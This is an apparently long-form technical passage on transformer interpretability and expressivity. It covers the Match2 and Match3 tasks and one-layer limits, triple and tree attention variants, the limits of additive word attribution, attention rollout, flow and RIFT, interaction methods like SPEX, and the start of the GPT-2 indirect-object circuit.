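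MLPs are the larger obstacle. The expansion still works until a neuron applies its non-linear function. In a model with one attention layer followed by an MLP, the input to each neuron is again a direct path plus a term for each head, so one can list which tokens excite the neuron and through which head. The output of the last MLP layer also affects the logits linearly. But the terms in a neuron's input don't contribute separately to its output. A token may have no effect because other tokens have pushed the input far below zero, or a large effect because they have brought it close to the threshold. Explaining a deep model this way would require knowing what each neuron represents, and Elhage and colleagues had little success finding neurons with a clear meaning.

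Researchers could still apply the method to circuits in which heads read the tokens or other heads directly. Large models form many induction heads, again through K-composition with a previous-token head. Anthropic has since studied induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. Copying also appears in models retrained to attend to fewer tokens.

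## Matching pairs and matching triples

The induction task is hard for one layer because the answer depends on two earlier tokens at once. A year before proving that bound, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) tested the more general idea that attention is fundamentally an operation on pairs in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*. They compared two tasks that differ only in whether the numbers must match in pairs or in triples.

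The input is a list of N whole numbers. All sums are modulo M, so only the remainder after division by M counts, as on a clock with M hours. For each number $x_i$ in the list, the model must output 1 or 0:

$$\text{Match2}_i = 1 \;\text{ if some } j \text{ has } x_i + x_j \equiv 0 \pmod M$$

$$\text{Match3}_i = 1 \;\text{ if some } j, k \text{ have } x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod M$$

For example, let M be 20 and the list be 3, 5, 9, 11, 12. Two of the numbers form a pair that adds up to 20, and the other three form a triple that does:

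| Number | Match2 | Match3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 (3 + 5 + 12) |
| 5 | 0 | 1 (3 + 5 + 12) |
| 9 | 1 (9 + 11) | 0 |
| 11 | 1 (9 + 11) | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 (3 + 5 + 12) |

### One head finds matching pairs

An attention head already computes a score for every pair of positions, so for Match2 it only needs a score that peaks when two numbers add up to a multiple of M. Sanford and colleagues place each number on a circle, at the angle $\theta_i = 2\pi x_i/M$. An MLP before the attention layer computes the sines and cosines, and the head uses these queries and keys:

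$$q_i = c\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i,\ 1), \qquad k_j = (\cos\theta_j,\ -\sin\theta_j,\ 0)$$

$$q_i \cdot k_j = c\,\cos(\theta_i + \theta_j)$$

The score reaches its maximum, c, exactly when the two numbers match. The construction also adds a blank token to the end of the list. This token's key is (0, 0, 1), so it scores c against every query. Its value is 0, while every number in the list has the value 1.

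These are the scores for 9 and 12 in the example, divided by c:

| Query | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 12 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1 |

If c is 200, the near misses at 0.95 get a weight of less than 0.0001. For the number 9, the head splits its attention equally between 11 and the blank token and outputs 0.5. For the number 12, it attends almost entirely to the blank token and outputs nearly 0. A second MLP then turns anything above 1/3 into 1 and anything below 1/6 into 0.

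The vectors need only three dimensions however long the list is, though c and the numerical precision must grow with M and N.

A number with two partners gets an output of 2/3, not twice 0.5, because the partners compete in the softmax. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, studied attention without softmax, where such contributions do add up. They proved that a single layer of it can represent any function of this form exactly:

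$$y_i = \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, w(x_j)$$

Here f is the strength of one token's effect on another, and w is a vector that expresses that effect. The result requires vectors with as many dimensions as there are different tokens, which is impractical for a large vocabulary. But the paper also proves an approximate version for shorter vectors.

### Why one layer cannot find matching triples

In Match3, the numbers 5 and 12 matter to the number 3 only in combination. But in a single layer, each of them enters the head's sums separately. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve Match3 on all lists only if

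$$m\,p\,H \;>\; C\,\frac{N}{\log\log N}$$

where m is the embedding dimension, p the number of bits of precision, H the number of heads and C a constant. Since log log N is still below 3 for a list of a million numbers, the layer must grow almost in proportion to the list.

The proof again involves two people with limited communication. Alice and Bob each have a string of n bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same position. This time both may send messages, but in the worst case they still need to exchange at least n bits.

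They turn their strings into a list for Match3. Let n be 3 and M be 20, and let the list begin with 1. The first number then has a match if two others add up to 19. For a 1 in the first, second or third place, Alice writes 2, 3 or 4, and Bob writes 17, 16 or 15. For a 0, either of them writes 1, which never helps to make 19. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob has 0, 1, 1, the list is

$$1,\;\; 2,\ 1,\ 4,\;\; 1,\ 16,\ 15$$

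4 and 15 add up to 19 because both strings have a 1 in the third position, so the first number has a match.

Alice and Bob can now run the one-layer model together, splitting each head's sums between them as in the proof about induction. For each head, Alice sends Bob the logarithm of her part of the denominator, and Bob adds his part and returns the total. Alice then sends her share of the weighted values, a vector of m numbers, and Bob completes the sum and applies the final MLP. The messages total about $m\,p\,H\log\log N$ bits, and this total must be at least n if the model always gives the right answer.

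The same game is easy for Match2, because only one value can match the first number. Alice and Bob can each check their own half of the list for that value and report the result in one bit.

Sanford and colleagues' list begins with 0 instead of 1. Their definition allows a number to appear more than once in a triple, so 0 always has a match because 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) excludes 0 from the task for this reason and proves a similar limit, that a one-layer transformer fails if its size grows more slowly than every fixed power of the list's length.

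The 2023 theorem covers one attention layer with limited precision and no causal mask. With a mask, the same argument works if the special number comes last, because the last position can attend to the whole list. The theorem lets the MLPs before and after attention compute any function of the vector at a single position, which is much more than real MLPs can do, so the failure must come from the attention layer. It also requires the model to be right on every list, and it is about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them.

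Like the induction bound, this one is weak for models of practical size. In the largest GPT-3 model, which Sanford and colleagues use as an example, a single head has 128 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, so $m\,p$ is 2,048, which is also the maximum number of tokens in the model's input. The bound becomes a real constraint when texts are much longer and heads stay the same size.

### Building a triple from a pair

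Two layers with one head each can solve the lists that Alice and Bob build, which are the lists used to prove the limit for one layer. The first layer checks whether Bob's half contains a partner for each of Alice's numbers, which is a Match2 problem. The second layer then checks, at the first position, whether any of her numbers has a partner.

*InfoFlow* (2026) gives a similar result for a task that seems to be about pairs. The model receives a list of vectors and must find the smallest value of $2(1 + x_s \cdot x_t)$ over all pairs. Two layers with one head each and six dimensions per head can approximate this value to any accuracy, but the task is hard for a single layer. Both members of the pair can be far from the position where the model gives its answer, so that position must combine information from two others.

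Sanford and colleagues also studied two easier versions of Match3. In Match3Bigram, the second and third numbers must be neighbours:

$$x_i + x_j + x_{j+1} \equiv 0 \pmod M$$

In the list 3, 5, 9, 11, 12, only 12 now has a match, because 3 and 5 are next to each other. The number 3 has none, because 5 and 12 are not. Two layers with one head each and three-dimensional vectors can solve this version of the task for lists of any length. The first layer adds each number to its right-hand neighbour, and the second runs the Match2 method on the sums. The first layer has much the same role as the previous-token head in an induction circuit.

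In Match3Local, the other two numbers must lie within K positions of $x_i$. A single layer with an embedding dimension proportional to K log N is enough. The attention head only copies the whole neighbourhood into one vector. The MLP, which the theory allows to compute any function, does all the matching by checking every triple in that neighbourhood.

Sanford and colleagues suggest that language mostly has this kind of structure. A model can link a subject, verb and object because the three words are usually close together, or because it can join two of them first and then add the third. They think Match2 could be a basic operation for tasks such as working out who a pronoun refers to, and that language modelling probably does not need Match3 in its general form.

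They offer no linguistic evidence for this and invite others to look for practical problems that involve triples and that transformers fail to solve. The suggestion is plausible for grammar, where a reader can infer from the verb what kind of subject and object to expect. It is less obvious for a logic puzzle or a long contract, where three distant clauses may conflict even though no two of them do.

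### Does the limit hold for many layers?

Sanford and colleagues conjectured that extra layers do not make the full Match3 task much easier. With D layers, the product $m\,p\,H\,D$ would still have to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of N.

Their informal argument starts with a list of random numbers in which, half of the time, someone has planted a matching triple. Any two numbers from the triple look random, so nothing indicates which pairs are worth combining. Suppose that each position can learn about at most $m\,p\,H\,D$ numbers by the last layer. The chance that any position has then seen two members of the triple is at most

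$$\frac{3\,(e\,m\,p\,H\,D)^2}{N}$$

This is small unless $m\,p\,H\,D$ is at least roughly $\sqrt{N}$. The weak point is the assumption about what information a position can receive, because an attention head can average over the whole list, so even a short vector can depend on every number in the list.

A transformer can solve the task by brute force. Sanford and colleagues describe one that, in each layer, copies a new batch of pairs to every position and tests them. The vector dimension times the number of layers, $m\,D$, must be proportional to N². With 1,000 numbers and 100-dimensional vectors, that would take about 10,000 layers.

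In March 2026, *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still described the conjecture as unproven. The paper proves a bound for a different task with triples, called 3-OV. The input is a collection of vectors of zeros and ones, and the task is to decide whether any three of them never all have a 1 in the same place. Computer scientists widely assume that no program can do this in substantially fewer than N³ steps. A transformer can be run in roughly $N^2\,m\,H\,D$ steps, so if the assumption holds, a transformer that solves 3-OV must have $m\,H\,D$ close to N or larger, however it divides its size between width and depth.

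This result depends on the assumption about 3-OV and on the MLPs being fast to compute. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Match3, because an ordinary program can solve it in about N² steps.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first bound for several layers that needs no such assumption. Their task is a chain of look-ups, and their proof relies on the causal mask. They also explain that models without a mask are harder to analyse because a bound of the kind that Sanford and colleagues conjecture would imply limits on simple types of logic circuit, and researchers have long failed to prove such limits.

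Some experimental evidence comes from a related task, 3SUM, in which the model must determine whether the input contains any matching triple. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports on a language model with four layers and 34 million parameters. The model learned 3SUM when the input was followed by meaningless filler tokens, but failed without them, even with five times as many passes through the training data. In one experiment, the input had 14 elements and 184 filler tokens. Fourteen elements form only 91 pairs, so each pair could have had its own position, though the experiment does not establish that the model used the space this way. A list of 14 is also far too short for the theorems to apply, so the failure without fillers probably reflects the limits of training, not the limits of what four layers can represent.

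### Attention built for triples

Another way to solve Match3 is to change attention itself. In third-order tensor attention, a head gives a score to each combination of three positions i, j and r. It has one set of queries q and two sets of keys, k and k′, and it multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$s_{ijr} = \sum_l q_{i,l}\; k_{j,l}\; k'_{r,l}$$

The softmax for position i runs over all pairs (j, r), and the head adds up products of two value vectors. Sanford and colleagues prove that one such head with five dimensions solves Match3. The construction is the same as for Match2, except the score is the cosine of a sum of three angles. But a text of 1,000 tokens needs a billion scores for each head, compared with a million for ordinary attention.

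Strassen attention, from the 2025 work that excluded zero, replaces the triple product with a sum of three scores for pairs:

$$s_{ijr} = q_i \cdot k_j + k_j \cdot k'_r + k'_r \cdot q_i$$

It can also solve Match3, and fast methods for multiplying matrices reduce its cost. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-Attention*, describe a general family that includes all these designs, in which a polynomial specifies which positions the head compares. They recommend a type called tree attention. Its simplest version drops the last term of the Strassen score, so the remaining comparisons form a chain from i to j to r. The numerator of the head's output then separates into two steps:

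$$\sum_{j,r} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j + k_j \cdot k'_r}\; v_j \odot v'_r \;=\; \sum_j e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}\; v_j \odot \Big(\sum_r e^{\,k_j \cdot k'_r}\, v'_r\Big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The sum in brackets doesn't depend on i, so the head can compute it once for each j and reuse it for every query. In Strassen attention, the third term connects r back to i, so the head can't reuse the sum this way.

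Chakrabarti and colleagues compare the designs on function composition, which means looking up one fact and using the result to look up another. For example, given that Sam lives in Toronto and Toronto is in Canada, the model should answer that Sam lives in Canada.

| Design | Steps for n tokens | Composes two functions | Composes three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | n² | no | no |
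| Third-order tensor | n³ | yes | no |
| Strassen | n^2.37 in theory | yes | no |
| Tree | n² | yes | yes |

The table covers what a single attention layer can do without growing as the text gets longer. The exponent 2.37 comes from a matrix method that nobody uses in practice, and realistic values are between 2.81 and 3. All four designs have much faster approximations if the entries of the queries and keys are small enough.

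Tree attention does in one layer roughly what two ordinary layers do in sequence. Position j first collects information from r, and position i then collects the result from j. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach. The queries and keys each go through their own round of attention before the head compares them, so both sides of a pair already contain context from other tokens.

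### What depth does to a pairwise operation

The limit on one layer does not imply that a transformer's output is a sum of effects between pairs of tokens. Match3Bigram is a simple counterexample.

In the list 3, 5, 12 with M = 20, the last number has a match. Letting each number stay the same or go up by one gives eight lists, and only the original has a match for its last number. If the output were a sum of terms that each depend on two of the three numbers, then adding the outputs for the lists with zero or two changes and subtracting those for the lists with one or three would give 0. Each term would cancel, because changing the number it doesn't depend on leaves its value the same but reverses its sign in the total. The actual total is 1.

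A two-layer model with one small head in each layer therefore computes something that no sum of pairwise effects between tokens can reproduce. Each head compares only two positions at a time, but by the second layer one of those positions contains the sum of two numbers, so the comparison involves three numbers. A third layer could compare positions that each contain information from several tokens, and later layers could combine even more.

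The same model is easy to explain if we pair parts of the model instead of tokens. One head adds neighbours, the next looks for a number that matches the sum, and a single link connects the two heads. A limit on what one layer can represent efficiently is compatible with both descriptions. It doesn't determine how strongly groups of words interact in a trained model's output, which researchers have to measure on real texts.

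## Scoring single words, routes and groups of words

The most common way to explain a model's output on a real text is to give each word a score. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, get these scores by running the model on altered copies of the text. LIME removes words at random and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values by adding the words back one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the output, and averaging over many orders. Both methods treat the output as a sum of separate contributions, at least for texts close to the original.

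### Why repeating a word breaks the sum

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a transformer's output can't equal such a sum of token weights on all texts, even if each weight can depend on the token's position. They consider a classifier that returns the log odds of one of two labels, for example that a review is positive.

Now suppose the text is the word "perfect" repeated k times. All the attention scores are equal, so each copy gets a weight of 1/k. The copies also have the same value vector v, so the head outputs

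$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v$$

This is the same vector for one copy as for a hundred. The residual stream also starts from the same vector each time, so the rest of the model gets the same input and must return the same log odds. But if "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, an additive model without a constant term returns 1.5 for one copy, 3 for two and 150 for a hundred.

Adding layers doesn't help, because after the first layer every position still holds the same vector whatever k is, so the argument applies again to each later layer. It also holds with a causal mask, any number of heads and any MLP. The only exceptions are additive models whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

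The proof assumes that the model has no information about position and that the two functions are exactly equal on every text up to some maximum length. It also depends on comparing texts of different lengths. If every text has n tokens, a head that attends equally to all the tokens returns the average of their values, and multiplying by n gives the sum. The theorem therefore rules out word scores that stay exact when someone deletes words, but not scores that stay exact when someone replaces them.

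Real models can also detect the length of a text. They encode positions, and some put a special token at the start, which gets a smaller share of evenly spread attention as the text grows. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little difference in practice. To turn averages back into sums, the MLP would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far more possible texts than an MLP of realistic size could memorize. This argument is weaker than the proof, because a network might learn a general rule for rescaling averages without memorizing each case.

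The experiments therefore used standard models with position information. Leemann and colleagues generated texts of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, gave each word a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and drew the labels from the sums of these weights. They then trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts and tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The transformers returned almost the same log odds however often the word appeared, and adding layers didn't change this. Simple fully connected networks trained on the same data came close to the correct straight line. Texts that repeat one word were equally unlike the training texts for both kinds of model.

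### Two scores for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative called SLALOM, which gives each token a value v and an importance s:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the output for a text that contains only that token. Its importance determines how much it counts when the text contains other tokens. This is the formula for a single attention head whose scores don't depend on the query, and a small transformer can represent it exactly.

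For example, let "great" have a value of 3 and an importance of 2, and "the" a value of 1 and an importance of −1. When the two words appear together, "great" gets 95% of the weight and the output is 2.91. So "the" has a positive effect alone but slightly lowers the output when added to "great". In one real movie review, "the" got a positive value and a very low importance.

In principle, one can find all the scores from texts of one or two tokens. A one-token text gives that token's value directly. A two-token text then gives the weight of each token, here (2.91 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.95 for the token with value 3. The logarithm of the ratio of the two weights is the difference in importance, here 3. This takes 2V − 1 runs for a vocabulary of V tokens. Small errors can distort the results, so in practice Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to more runs.

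A weakness of SLALOM is that its output is an average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values in the text. If "not" and "bad" are both negative alone, the score for "not bad" must also be negative. SLALOM captures how words compete for attention, but not changes in what a word means.

### Whether an approximation is good enough

Users of LIME or SHAP need scores that approximate the model near the text they are looking at, not scores that hold for every text. The theorem has no bearing on the size of the error in that approximation.

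The error depends on the size of the change to the text. For SLALOM, Leemann and colleagues derive the effect of a very small change in the presence of token i as $\alpha_i\,(v(t_i) - F)$. In the example, this gives 0.09 for "great" and −0.09 for "the". The value for "the" is almost exactly right, since removing the word raises the output by 0.09. The value for "great" is far too small, since removing the word lowers the output by 1.91, from 2.91 to 1. LIME and SHAP do better here because they remove whole words, but they still summarize effects of very different sizes in one number.

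Leemann and colleagues tested this by removing up to ten random tokens from movie and restaurant reviews and using each method to predict the change in the output. The version of SLALOM they fit for this purpose had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. The single-score methods all had similar errors, well above SLALOM's, which may indicate a limit on how accurately any sum of scores can predict the change.

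Single scores did much better when only their order mattered. In a standard test that ranks the words and then changes the text in that order, SHAP and a single-score version of SLALOM both averaged 0.032 (lower is better). LIME averaged 0.094, mostly because of a poor result on GPT-2, but did as well as the others on BERT. The reply therefore works for finding which words mattered most in a review, but is much less convincing for working out what the model would have done without them.

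### Adding up routes through the layers

Computing scores from altered texts requires many runs of the model. Another group of methods uses the attention weights from a single run and traces them from the output back to the input. The last layer's weights alone are a poor guide to which input tokens mattered, because by that layer each position contains information from many tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced two ways to trace attention through all the layers. Both begin by averaging the attention patterns of all heads in a layer. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, they then mix this average, W, with the identity matrix I in equal parts:

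$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,W + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers. A token's score is the sum, over all routes from it to the output, of the product of the weights along each route. Attention flow instead treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the token to the output. For example, a two-step route with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 after mixing adds 0.06 to the rollout score but could carry a flow of 0.2.

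Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking with the ones from attention. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment model, where they compared the scores with gradients instead, no method had a correlation above 0.14.

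That first model had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that with a mask, both methods would favour the first tokens in a text, and they recommended correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text and found that rollout located the relevant words poorly in question answering, with a mean average precision of 23 compared with 74 for AtMan's own method. Attention flow was too slow to test on large models.

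Attention weights also leave out what a head copies. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) scaled BERT's attention weights up from zero to their actual values and tracked how sensitive the prediction was to each one. Some connections to a separator token had large weights but contributed very little to the prediction. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

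Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, take the copied vectors into account. Their method splits each residual stream vector y into its separate contributions, including one for each attended position, and measures how close each part z comes to the whole:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If y is (4, 2) and its parts are (4, 0) and (0, 2), the proximities are 4 and 2, so the first part gets two thirds of the importance. The method starts from the vector that produces the prediction, keeps every part whose importance is above a threshold, and repeats this for the vectors those parts came from.

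This took about 5 seconds on a set of 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automatic search by patching. It also needs no second prompt for comparison. Ferrando and Voita show why this matters with prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 32. An earlier patching study compared these with prompts whose year ended in 01. But the model still has to find a larger number after 01, and the same heads were active in both cases. When the comparison year ended in 00 instead, the heads that compare the numbers became less important.

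The drawback is a less specific result. *The Same But Different* (2024) notes that the method tends to find larger circuits with more general-purpose parts. The method also treats the attention weights as constants, so, like the path expansion with frozen patterns, it can show what a head copied but not why the head attended where it did.

Yu and Xia (2026), in *Harmonic Circuit*, tested whether such routes matter by removing them. They asked two models that write music as text to predict the final chord of a folk tune or chorale. For each prediction they built a graph of information flow and extracted its strongest connections, fewer than 6% of all connections between different positions. Setting the attention weights of these connections to zero removed most of the models' ability to predict the right chord, while doing the same to an equal number of random connections changed almost nothing.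 The random connections are a weak comparison, since most attention weights in a long text are tiny and removing them takes away little attention. Each prediction also had its own set of routes, so the experiment did not reveal one mechanism shared by all the predictions.

### Following only the best route

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, October 2026) showed how badly the bias towards early tokens affects rollout and flow in current language models. In a model with 28 layers, a route to the last position can move forward in any layer, so there are 28 routes from the token just before it and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. Any method that adds up routes therefore tends to give early tokens high scores, regardless of their content. Jin and colleagues prove that if all connections were equally strong, the attention flow from a token would grow in proportion to its distance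 from the end, and rollout would grow even faster.

RIFT scores a token by its single best route instead. It uses the same mixed attention weights as rollout and treats each connection as an electrical wire whose resistance is 1 divided by the weight. The resistance of a route is the sum over its layers:

$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{A^{\ell}_{j_\ell\, j_{\ell-1}}}$$

where $j_\ell$ is the position of the route after layer ℓ. The token's score is 1 divided by the smallest resistance of any route from it to the answer position. Staying at the same position costs between 1 and 2 per layer. Moving to another position costs 2 divided by the attention weight, so a weight of 0.5 costs 4 and a weight of 0.1 costs 20. Two strong moves can thus be better than one weak one, but one very weak connection ruins a route.

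Jin and colleagues tested the scores on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Most prompts were artificial look-up tasks, in which the model had to find a letter in a list of records such as "river: M". In the two-hop version, one record led to another. The other prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset. In each prompt, they replaced 12 words one at a time with similar words and measured how much the model's preference for the answer changed. They did this twice, with different replacements. They fixed the comparison and the rule for success before measuring these effects on the 576 test prompts.

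The table gives the average rank correlation between each score and the effect of replacing a word. "Nearness" ranks words by how close they are to the end of the prompt.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Nearness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up, one step | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Look-up, two steps | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
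| SQuAD questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Attention flow ranked the words by position, from first to last, in 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models. RIFT did better than all three alternatives in each of the nine sets of prompts, by 0.23 to 0.88. The effects of replacing a word are noisy, since two different replacements of the same word agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77 to 96% as well as the other replacement did, and it took a few milliseconds per prompt.

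Much of this success comes from finding the right record or answer word. On the artificial tasks, a score that only marked the words of the relevant records would have reached 0.65 to 0.70, more than RIFT did. On SQuAD, RIFT did slightly better than a similar score. It ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts, and among the less important words its scores still had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.44 with the measured effects.

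The routes are very simple. In 94 to 100% of prompts, the best route from the token containing the answer stayed at that token's position, moved once to the end of the prompt, and remained there. For the Qwen3 models on the artificial tasks, 87% of these moves happened in one layer of each model. This fits a pairwise account in which the last position reads the answer directly from the answer token's position. However, Jin and colleagues did not intervene on that layer, and they only hypothesize that the best route works so well because content travels along a few strong connections.

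The prompts were also short, at most 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. Jin and colleagues tested rollout and flow only without the correction for position that Abnar and Zuidema had recommended, so some of the gap may be avoidable. RIFT also gives each word a single unsigned number, so it can show that "not" matters in "not good", but not that it reverses the effect of "good".

### Scoring groups of words

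To capture such effects, a method has to score combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although removing "never" makes the sentence negative.

Suppose a sentiment model gives these outputs when one masks either word, that is, replaces it with a mask token:

| "never" | "fails" | Output |
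|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 2 |
| kept | masked | −1 |
| masked | kept | −2 |
| masked | masked | 1 |

Let x be 1 for a word that stays and −1 for a word that is masked. The table then equals

$$f = 0.5\,x_{\text{never}} + 1.5\,x_{\text{never}}\,x_{\text{fails}}$$

The best possible sum of single-word effects keeps only the first term, which accounts for 10% of the variation in the outputs; the other 90% comes from the pair.

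Any function of masked words has a unique expansion of this kind, called a Fourier transform, with one coefficient for every group of words. Since n words form $2^n$ groups, earlier methods that checked every interaction were impractical beyond about 20 words. SPEX can handle around 1,000 because it assumes that only a few coefficients are large.

SPEX chooses its masks using a pattern from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals. Running the model on these masks combines all the coefficients into a much smaller number of totals. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the masks systematically. Each shift either flips the sign of a total or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words belong to the large coefficient, so the pattern of flips identifies those words. With the settings that Kang and colleagues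 used, this takes tens of thousands of model runs for a single text.

The researchers tested SPEX on movie reviews, questions about paragraphs, and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They then masked each text in 10,000 new ways and checked how well the fitted expansion predicted the model's outputs. On long inputs, the expansion was up to 20% more accurate than single-word scores. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

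Another example uses a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words (the two "trolley"s, "pulling" and "lever"), which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle as a whole.

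Most of the interactions SPEX found involved fewer than five words or sentences, which is encouraging for anyone who wants short explanations. But the method partly ensures this result, because Kang and colleagues set the error correction to allow for groups of about five at most. SPEX could easily have missed larger ones.

### Large interactions and their smaller parts

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using a regularity in the results of SPEX. When a group of words has one of the largest coefficients for a text, the smaller groups made by removing one word usually do too. The paper measured the share of these smaller groups that were also among the largest. In the example above, the pair "never fails" would score one half, because "never" has a coefficient of its own and "fails" does not. The average score was consistently above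 80% for 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image captioning task.

ProxySPEX therefore masks the text at random and fits a series of decision trees to the outputs, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. These trees are good at finding interactions that grow one word at a time. An exact formula then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of these were enough to keep the accuracy. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, and on sets of 64 to 128 sentences. Its predictions were on average 15 to 25% more accurate than those of LASSO, a method that fits a weighted sum and drops the small weights. After a certain point, more runs barely improved LASSO, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. SHAP was much less accurate than LASSO on the same kind of test and could do worse than always guessing the average output,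 even though it had ranked words well in the experiments of Leemann and colleagues.

One might conclude from the 80% figure that models build large interactions out of smaller ones. The figure doesn't establish this, because the Fourier expansion creates smaller terms even when only the whole group matters. In Match3, masking any member of a lone matching triple destroys the match. The output is 1 when all three numbers are present and 0 otherwise, which equals

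$$\frac{(1+x_1)(1+x_2)(1+x_3)}{8}$$

This multiplies out to eight terms of equal size: a constant, three for single numbers, three for pairs and one for the triple. It would get a perfect score on Butler and colleagues' test, although no single number or pair has any effect without the rest. The regularity is useful for finding interactions quickly, but what it implies about the model depends on how one defines an interaction.

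Masking also creates texts that nobody would write. ProxySPEX picks uniformly from all possible masks, so on average half the words are missing. The accuracy tests also use random masks, so a high score shows that the method predicts the model's response well on text with many words missing. A writer who changes "never fails" to "rarely fails" replaces a word instead of removing it, and an interaction that is strong under masking may be weak under that kind of change.

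Even a perfect expansion would describe only the model's behaviour. Two models with the same outputs on every masked text would get the same coefficients, even if one used an attention head to link "never" to "fails" and the other used an MLP. Butler and colleagues present their method as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter before asking how the model computes with them.

The same method can be applied to parts of a model. Butler and colleagues switched off different sets of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. They looked separately at three early, three middle and three late layers. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the later layers. By taking interactions into account, they could also remove more heads than LASSO could for the same loss of accuracy.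 These results show which heads matter jointly, but not what the heads read or write, or the order in which they depend on each other.

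## Choosing the right name in GPT-2: a circuit of attention heads

Explaining a behaviour through attention heads requires knowing what each head reads, what it writes and which later heads use the result. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked this out for one narrow task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification.

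A person could choose the right name by finding all the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does much the same.

The measure of performance is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, the average difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts, but the average probability of that name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the same model, about 80%, probably because it counts any next word except the right name as an error.

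### Testing one connection at a time

To find out which later part uses a head's output, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. It needs a second prompt with the same grammar but no repeated name, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". To find out whether head B's query depends on what head A writes, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
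2. Run it on the original prompt again, holding every head at its saved output except A, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. Record the query that B would now compute.
3. Run it on the original prompt once more, put the recorded query in place of B's own, and let all later parts respond. Measure the logit difference.

Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, A can affect B only through the residual stream and the MLPs between them. If the logit difference drops in step 3, B's query depends on A and the answer depends on that query. The same procedure works for B's keys and values. It also works for the final residual stream, where it measures A's direct effect on the answer.

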